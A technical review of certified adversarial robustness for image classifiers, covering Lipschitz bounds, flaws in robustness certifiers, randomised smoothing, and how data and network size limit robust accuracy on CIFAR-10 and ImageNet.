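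### Why attention has no global bound

LipNeXt borrows parts of the transformer design but omits attention layers, whose slope can grow without limit, as in the earlier example of three numbers. To see why, suppose an attention layer compares an input q with two others, a and b, and outputs a weighted average of those two.

The products qa and qb set the weights, and a small change in q changes the difference between them by a − b times as much. The resulting shift in weight moves the output between a and b, which multiplies the effect by a − b again. At q = 0, the slope of the output with respect to q is (a − b)²/4. Because the weights depend on the inputs, unlike those of a linear layer, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

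One alternative to dot-product attention uses the negative squared distance between two inputs to score the pair. Brau and colleagues note that this version is Lipschitz, but that its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. They know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certifiers that gave false guarantees

All these certificates depend on a program that computes the norms correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several ways to make the published GloRo code certify images that were not robust.

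In the most extreme case, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer. This hardly changes the network's true Lipschitz constants, but a bug made the certification program compute tiny ones. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could exploit the bug to publish a fragile network as a robust one.

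A second bug made the program certify any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its correct certificate is zero. In a third failure, rounding gave networks with very small weights Lipschitz constants of 0.

The usual algorithm for spectral norms, the power method, also has a weakness. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it repeatedly by WᵀW so that it turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and then returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This ratio never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a certificate that is too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW several times, squaring the spectral norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undoes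 the repeated squaring of the norm.

For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the perpendicular one unchanged, with v starting halfway between the two, the estimates are:

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

With ten such layers, the true product of norms is 59,049, but the power method's starting values multiply to only 3,125, so the certificates would be 19 times too large.

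Leino and colleagues run the power method until it converges before certifying, so the error should normally be tiny. Tobler and colleagues confirmed this on an honestly trained MNIST network. At a radius of 0.3, the original program certified 95.76% of the test images, and their replacement, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, certified 95.74%.

### Rounding inside the network

The replacement certifier uses exact fractions, but computers usually store the numbers of the network it certifies in 32-bit floating point, which rounds them to about seven significant digits. This rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so the network as a computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant.

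*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows that floating-point rounding can invalidate even a proven certificate. For networks with ordinary rounding and no tampering, the counterexamples had radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard radii found none. In a second case, an attacker who controls the weights adds 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracts the effect in the output layer. The two steps nearly cancel in exact arithmetic. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding partly erases the small differences that distinguish the digits.

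The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and Tobler and colleagues' certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found a valid image within that radius that the network labeled differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

The repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. It certifies an image only if every lead exceeds εK plus the largest error that rounding could cause, both at the image and anywhere in the ball around it. The method rejected all known false certificates. It also runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds.

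The allowance reduces certified accuracy, but measuring the rounding error against a more precise run of the same network recovers some of the loss:

| Network and radius | Ignoring rounding | With the allowance | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The rounding allowance has the largest adverse effect on CIFAR-10 because it grows with the size of the numbers, and CIFAR-10 images have many large values compared with the radius. A machine-checked proof covers the theory, but the program itself is unverified.

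The experiments cover fully connected ReLU networks with at most a few thousand hidden units, much smaller than BRONet and LipNeXt. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout training as well as on the final check.

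## Randomised smoothing as a way to make a classifier Lipschitz

Networks with a global Lipschitz bound need specially built layers, which rules out ordinary attention, but randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. The resulting classifier has scores that change slowly as the image changes, however steep the original classifier's scores are.

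Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for the method, and Li and colleagues improved it, but both certified radii were smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote alone.

### Voting under noise

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every value in the image. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the original classifier, called the base classifier, labels a noisy copy of x as c. The smoothed classifier uses these probabilities as its scores and picks the class with the highest score.

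Suppose the base classifier labels positive numbers "cat" and negative ones "dog". Its label jumps at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to an input x, the probability of "cat" is Φ(x/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. This probability rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.64, and its slope never exceeds 0.80. It has no jump because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution, so the base classifier labels them "cat" almost equally often.

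### The Lipschitz property and its proof

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove a more precise result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, to each probability, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm. In the example, the score equals x/0.5, so its slope is exactly 1/σ = 2.

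The proof bounds the slope in an arbitrary direction u, where Z is the noise divided by σ:

1. The slope of p_c in direction u is 1/σ times the average of Z·u, counting only the draws that the base classifier labels c and treating the others as zero.
2. Hold p_c(x) fixed at p. The average is largest when the draws labelled c are exactly those with the largest values of Z·u, because moving the label from a draw with a smaller value to one with a larger value always raises it. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to u.
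3. For that classifier the average is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The slope of p_c is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes leaves 1/σ.

The slope of the base classifier never enters the argument. Step 3 also gives a limit for the untransformed probabilities. Since φ is never larger than about 0.40, their slope is at most 0.40/σ. (Salman and colleagues state a limit twice as large in a separate lemma, because they do not use the fact that probabilities cannot be negative.)

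### The certified radius

Φ⁻¹ always increases, so the transformed scores have the same winner as the probabilities. Let p_A and p_B be the two largest probabilities. The margin between their transformed scores is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and L is 1/σ, so the familiar bound m/(2L) becomes

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues had proved the same radius by a different method. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Using the untransformed probabilities would certify a radius of only 0.50. At this noise level, that radius could never exceed 0.63, even if every noisy copy of the input were assigned the same class, whereas the radius from the transformed scores has no upper limit.

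Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that the two probabilities alone can guarantee. For every longer perturbation, some base classifier has the same probabilities at x, but its smoothed version changes label. A particular smoothed classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose σ = 1 and the base classifier labels inputs between −0.61 and 0.61 "dog" and all others "cat". At zero, about 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so the smoothed label is "cat" with a certificate of 0.1. Moving the input in either direction increases the share of copies labelled "cat", so no perturbation changes the smoothed label.

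### The guarantee does not cover the original classifier

In the same example, the base classifier labels zero as "dog", and its boundary is 0.61 away. The certificate for "cat" therefore gives no information about the base classifier's robustness. A base classifier could mislabel an image 0.001 away from x while the smoothed one has a certificate of 0.64, because a sufficiently thin region of errors hardly affects the vote. A user has to run the vote for every prediction to benefit from the guarantee. *Position* (2025) adds that these certificates apply to additive perturbations, so they do not automatically cover changes such as rotating the image.

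### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate them as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, use one minus the bound for p_B, which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

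If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. But the sample size also limits the radius that can be certified, because even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p_A is 1. With 100,000 votes, the limit is 3.8σ.

The 0.1% risk of a false certificate applies to each image separately. Hu and colleagues, who developed the deterministic LipNeXt, argue that this risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated, because by the same formula the risk can be reduced to one in a million with no extra samples if the largest certificate drops from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

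The computation required is a more serious drawback. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU hours for certifying all 50,000 validation images. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by altering images so that the two leading classes get nearly equal votes.

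*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network's features as linear near the image. Its radii therefore depend on how accurate that approximation is, and are not directly comparable with radii computed by sampling.

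### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones. Salman and colleagues then trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

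*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoids training a special classifier. It first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by denoising, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem allows any base classifier, so it covers the two networks together. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use this combination but let a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image. They compare it with Multiscale, a 2024 method that also varies the noise. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the 2019 results first:

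| Method | σ | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
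| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 17% over Multiscale at the three middle radii. Fixed noise of 0.5 does better than both methods at those radii, so varying the noise helps only by also covering radius 2.0. Salman and colleagues had already reached a certified accuracy of 28% at that radius in 2019, however.

At a radius of 1, diffusion denoising certifies 52.4% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because its certificates are probabilistic and take 10,000 passes through the network instead of one. Even so, the large gap suggests that being able to use any network as the base helps a lot.

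### Why more noise is not always better

Doubling σ halves the limit on the slope, but the extra noise also hides more of the image. Suppose there are two classes, and the winning class has a probability of 0.9 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 the certified radius grows only if that probability stays above 0.74, because below that the margin shrinks by a larger factor than the limit on the slope.

On ImageNet, this loss usually outweighs the gain. In both pairs of fixed-noise results, σ = 0.5 certifies more images than σ = 1 at every radius up to 1.5. It certifies none at 2.0 only because its sample size is too small to certify that radius. On CIFAR-10, more noise already helped at a radius of 1.5. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.5 to 1, the share of images certified at that radius rose from 8% to 14%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 66% to 47%.

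Noise can also erase a class from part of the input space, as it did with the "dog" interval in the earlier example. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but the theorem assumes that σ is the same everywhere. Sun and colleagues adapt the Lipschitz proof to show that σ only has to be constant within the certified ball. They also use smoothing to certify the choice of σ, and take the smaller of the two radii. This raised the average time per CIFAR-10 image from 14 to 23 seconds.

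### ℓ∞ perturbations in high dimensions

The Lipschitz constant 1/σ applies to the ℓ2 norm. On an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The vote alone is not enough to certify a larger ℓ∞ radius, because the corners of the larger ℓ∞ ball lie outside the ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any point outside the ℓ2 ball, some base classifier with the same vote gives a different smoothed prediction at that point.

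For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues' certified accuracy was about 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75. At the smaller ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they certified 68.2% of images, which was better than the deterministic methods they compared against.

For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388. Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. A radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 certificate of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that requires a σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white.

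Higher resolution does not necessarily shrink the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. Doubling an image's width and height therefore allows twice the σ, and so twice the ℓ2 radius, at the same accuracy. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. It shrinks when the extra values do not help the classifier tolerate more noise.

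### Smoothness imposed directly

Comparisons of training methods could not separate the effect of a small slope from the other effects of the training that produced it. In randomised smoothing, averaging limits the slope of the smoothed classifier, whatever base classifier is used.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this limit adds no robustness. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves all its labels unchanged for any σ. An input 0.64 from the boundary has a winning probability of 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and 0.74 at σ = 1. The certificate is 0.64 in both cases because the margin shrinks as much as the slope.

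Deep networks do become more robust when smoothed. Cohen and colleagues attacked an unsmoothed network that had the same architecture as the smoothed classifier's base network but had trained only on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was well below the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy. But the base network had also trained on noisy images, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply without this training. The slope limit is 1/σ with or without noise training, so the drop must come from the margins.

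Smoothing keeps the slope small, but training has to keep the votes for the correct class well ahead, which also explains the improvement by Salman and colleagues. Their training raised certified accuracy at each noise level they tested, so a smaller bound on the slope cannot account for the gain. They also found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier worked less well than training the smoothed classifier.

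Training on noise seems to flatten the base network as well. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) estimated local Lipschitz constants by searching for steep slopes near CIFAR-10 images. The estimate for a ResNet-110 was 235 when trained without noise, 27 with training noise of 0.12, and 3.8 with noise of 1.0. The product of the layers' norms stayed around ten billion or higher, so only the local estimate showed the change. They do not report margins for these networks, and some of the fall may reflect less confident answers.

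Delattre and colleagues use this flatness to explain why smoothed classifiers usually resist attacks beyond their certified radii. The standard radius must hold even for the worst possible base classifier, whose label changes abruptly at a linear boundary. If the base classifier's probabilities change gradually, the radius is larger. When the researchers used estimated slopes to calculate the radii, certified accuracy came closer to accuracy under attack. These larger radii are estimates, not certificates. The attack also did not target the smoothed classifier, so it probably overstated how much robustness remained to be explained.

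## The data and network size that a smooth, accurate classifier needs

When classes are separated, some smooth classifier is both accurate and robust, but training has not found one for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best network classifies only about 74% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 8/255. The training sets may contain too few images to determine the right function, or the networks may be too small to represent it. Theorists have proved that either can happen, and experiments suggest that the shortage of data is the main cause.

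### Why robustness can take more examples

In 2018, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly under attack, but only 47% of test images correctly under the same conditions. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether any other learning method could have done better with the same number of examples. They answered this for an artificial problem with two classes. Points in one class are centred on a vector θ of length √d, where d is the number of input values, and points in the other are centred on −θ. Each value has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to d^(1/4).

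A single example is enough to build an accurate linear classifier, whose weights are the example multiplied by its label, 1 or −1. Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 3 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. New inputs from the first class then score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 950, so almost none score below zero. However, the noise in the example makes the weights too large. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, about 12,600, and nearly always succeeds. If the weights were exactly θ, the same attack would lower the score by only 5,000 and nearly always fail.

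Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n. When noise dominates the weights, an attack of size ε lowers the score by roughly εσd/√n, while the average score is d. So n must exceed about ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any learning method needs about this many examples, up to a factor of log d.

The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. But rounding each value to 1 or −1 before classifying undoes any small perturbation, so robustness takes no more examples than accuracy does. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may explain why networks became robust on MNIST much sooner than on CIFAR-10.

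### A robust classifier that is out of reach

For CIFAR-10, √d is only about 55, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which the gap is exponential. Each input has d features. The first d − 1 are randomly 1 or −1 and pick out one corner of a hypercube. An arbitrary rule labels each corner 1 or −1. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

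1. An accurate classifier is easy to learn, because the sign of the last feature is the label.
2. A perfectly robust classifier exists. It rounds the first d − 1 features to 1 or −1 and looks up the label of that corner, so no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 1 can fool it.
3. A tiny perturbation sets the last feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to know the rule. If a corner did not appear in the training data, then any guess about its label is right half the time, averaged over all possible rules.

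For 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's proof uses d = 23. The hypercube then has about 4.2 million corners, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can therefore exceed 50.6% average robust accuracy.

Inputs with different labels are at different corners, so they are at least 2 apart. The classes are therefore r-separated with r = 1, and the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues is perfectly robust here. Its scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But building it requires knowing the label of every corner.

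This is a worst case because the rule has no pattern, so the label of one corner doesn't help predict the labels of its neighbours, whereas photographs that look alike usually show the same thing. Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit on the data required. If all input values lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust with ℓ∞ radius r, about 37 × (1/r)^d examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius r/2. For r = 0.1 and d = 3,072 colour values, that is 37 × 10^3072 images.

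Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have colour values, so the real requirement should be much smaller. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as more CIFAR-10 images are used, and estimated an effective dimension of about 28. Even at that dimension, bringing the typical nearest neighbour to within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images. A nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore infeasible, though a network that finds patterns in the images might need far fewer.

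### Training-set size on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less. Accuracy kept improving with up to a million generated images, although the gains shrank when the network stayed the same size.

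They offer a simple explanation for the steady gain per doubling. Suppose only the k training images nearest to a test image affect its label. The nth image added to the training set has about a k/n chance of being one of them. Going from 1,000 images to 2,000 then adds as many new neighbours, on average, as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

To find out whether CIFAR-10 has anything like the tiny last feature of the hypercube, they used principal component analysis. This method finds perpendicular directions in the space of images and orders them by how much the images vary along each one. Prach and Lampert then kept only some of the 3,072 directions and trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left. The table gives results on test images:

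| Directions kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, standard network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The directions from 513 onwards hold only 2% of the variance, but a standard network can reach 85% accuracy from them alone. They are useless for certified robustness, where accuracy is 9%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The fourth row, which comes closest to the hypercube, combines large features that generalise poorly with small ones that generalise well. A network trained on it can be accurate but not very robust.

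In the second row, the first 512 directions alone are enough for 91% accuracy and nearly all the certified accuracy, so the small directions mostly repeat information also found in larger ones. This makes the comparison with the hypercube less worrying, because the hypercube's large features are useless without the complete rule, while those in CIFAR-10 generalise fairly well, and better with more data.

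The networks in these experiments were large enough to fit their training images. When trained without random crops and flips, a 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Prach and Lampert also trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture could therefore achieve high accuracy or high certified accuracy, but no setting they tried achieved both.

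### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. If a network with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions with error clearly below the label noise, its global Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as n and d grow takes about nd.

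For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest possible slope is about 10 with 10,000 parameters, 5 with 40,000 and 1 with a million. The proof is a counting argument:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. In high dimensions, its values at random inputs cluster within about L/√d of their average.
2. To match labels that are randomly 1 or −1, the function must take values far from its average at many of the n inputs. The chance of this is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
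3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. If nd/L² is much larger than p, then it is unlikely that any of them fits the data.

Step 1 relies on isoperimetry, the assumption that every Lipschitz function of the input stays close to its average with high probability. It holds for Gaussian inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Bubeck and Sellke think the assumption is realistic for images, but they have not measured it. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the assumption and get a weaker bound of √(n/p), which lacks the factor d. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for networks of any size. For 50,000 images with an effective dimension of 28, n^(1/d) is only about 1.5.

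The labels must also contain noise, since otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly. The law does not apply to a network that stops training once its error reaches the noise level. The weights must not be too large, a condition that Bubeck and Sellke prove is necessary for networks with three or more layers. The main theorem uses squared error, which requires outputs close to the labels, so dividing all the scores by ten does not avoid the law, as it might if only the predicted class mattered.

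Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real data with many caveats. For MNIST's 60,000 training images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The prediction is rough, but much closer than the tens of thousands of parameters suggested by the rule of one per example. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. LipNeXt, with two billion, is still below that range.

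### Slopes near the data

The law constrains the global Lipschitz constant but puts almost no limit on the slope at a typical input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope, because the steep parts can occupy a tiny share of the space. A network with far fewer than nd parameters could therefore have a small local Lipschitz constant around nearly every test image. The law is a serious obstacle for networks that rely on a global bound, but a much weaker one for local certificates.

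*The Price of Robustness* gives a version of the law for classifiers that avoids this problem by bounding the average distance to the decision boundary, as Peter (2026) describes in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*. Let p now be the logarithm of the number of available classifiers, and suppose p is at least n. If one of them fits all n examples, the average distance is at most of order p/(n√d). Keeping that distance constant as d grows would require p to be about n√d, which is less than the nd in the original law.

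Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 result that a simple kind of network with a random, fixed first layer stays fragile at every size. The law also concerns only the fit to training examples, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust error on new examples.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, supply part of the link. Suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.25, and a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits the training examples with a mean squared error of 0.09. Perturbations of size 0.1 can raise its training error to at most (0.3 + 0.1)², or 0.16. Its error on new examples cannot be lower than 0.25, because the noise is unpredictable. The error on new examples therefore exceeds the perturbed training error by at least 0.09, even though the function is smooth. Smoothness limits how much perturbations can worsen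 the fit to the training examples, including the fit to their noise.

### Separated classes can need enormous networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study classifiers directly and assume separated classes with no label noise. A ReLU network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly label any N separated training points. But a network that is also robust on new inputs may need a size that grows exponentially with d, even when a hyperplane separates the two classes.

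The proof uses nearly the same construction as Prach and Lampert's hypercube. Li and colleagues place points on a grid in the first d − 1 dimensions, give each one an arbitrary label, and shift it slightly up or down in the last dimension according to that label. A plane between the two levels classifies every point correctly, but a small perturbation can remove the shift, so a robust network has to store the labels of most of the grid. With five grid positions per dimension and d = 20, the grid has about 19 trillion points, and for at least one way of labelling them, no network of moderate size can classify them robustly.

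The labels here also have no pattern, so the theorem proves that some separated classes are this hard but leaves open whether photographs are. Li and colleagues give a reason for caution in applying it to photographs. They prove that if separation is the only assumption, a network may need exponential size just to be accurate. Ordinary networks classify photographs accurately, so photographs must have helpful structure that the assumption leaves out.

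One such structure is low dimension. If the inputs lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space, the exponent depends mainly on k instead of d. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 for the dimension of MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. A grid with five positions per dimension has about ten million points in 10 dimensions and about 10^548 in 784. The network size still has to grow exponentially with k in the worst case, and the upper bound on that size covers only perturbed images that stay on the surface. The faint noise patterns that fool networks probably move images off the surface, so a network of this size might not resist them.

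### How robust accuracy has grown with scale

These theorems allow almost anything between about nd parameters and an impossible number, so measurements are more informative. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They found that the loss under attack followed a formula of the form

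A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better generated images lower both B and E.

With good images, the formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for their data. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point above the previous record, which a 267-million-parameter network had set with the same amount of computation. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and over 10^21 arithmetic operations, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

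That result is still the best on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues gave 74% as the highest accuracy under attack in October 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same network first on the public ranking. Accuracy under attack therefore rose by about 27 points between 2018 and 2024 and has hardly moved since. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the highest accuracy under attack listed by RobustBench is about 42.7%.

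Network size no longer looks like the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. For its 50,000 training images, nd is 1.4 million with an effective dimension of 28, and 154 million if every colour value counts as a dimension. Researchers already train networks larger than that, and these fit their training images robustly. Accuracy also rises when generated images are added, which fits the idea that data is the scarcer resource, although larger datasets eventually require larger networks too.

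Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. They estimate that this would require 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The estimate extrapolates so far that it could easily be wrong by a large factor, and a better training method would change it. Even so, enlarging the 2024 method alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

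### When the perturbation changes the right answer

The predicted ceiling is below 100% partly because some attacks change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

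By this rule, 727 of the images were no longer valid. In about 39% of those, the attack produced a recognisable object from another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others no longer showed anything clear. Earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. This makes sense because an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people also use.

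Suppose a small photograph of a horse turns into a convincing picture of a deer after an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. As with the altered MNIST digits of Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier that is robust at that distance gets the second picture wrong. To get both right, the horse's lead over the deer has to change sign between them. If the lead goes from 1 to −1, the slope must be at least 2 ÷ (8/255), or about 64. A smoother score would have to accept smaller margins or mislabel one of the pictures. Making the classifier smooth enough to certify the horse at 8/255 would therefore be a mistake. (The deer picture is not in the dataset, so it does not contradict the measured separation of CIFAR-10's classes.)

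If people would correctly label all the altered images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The evidence for this agreement is thin, because all three people belonged to the research team and the images they saw were designed to fool the network rather than people. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered photographs, so the attack did not cause all of their mistakes.

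Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. Changed labels therefore account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures, and most of the failures are real errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary signs that the attacks used during training create invalid images. When they do, adversarial training penalises the network for recognising what the altered image now shows.
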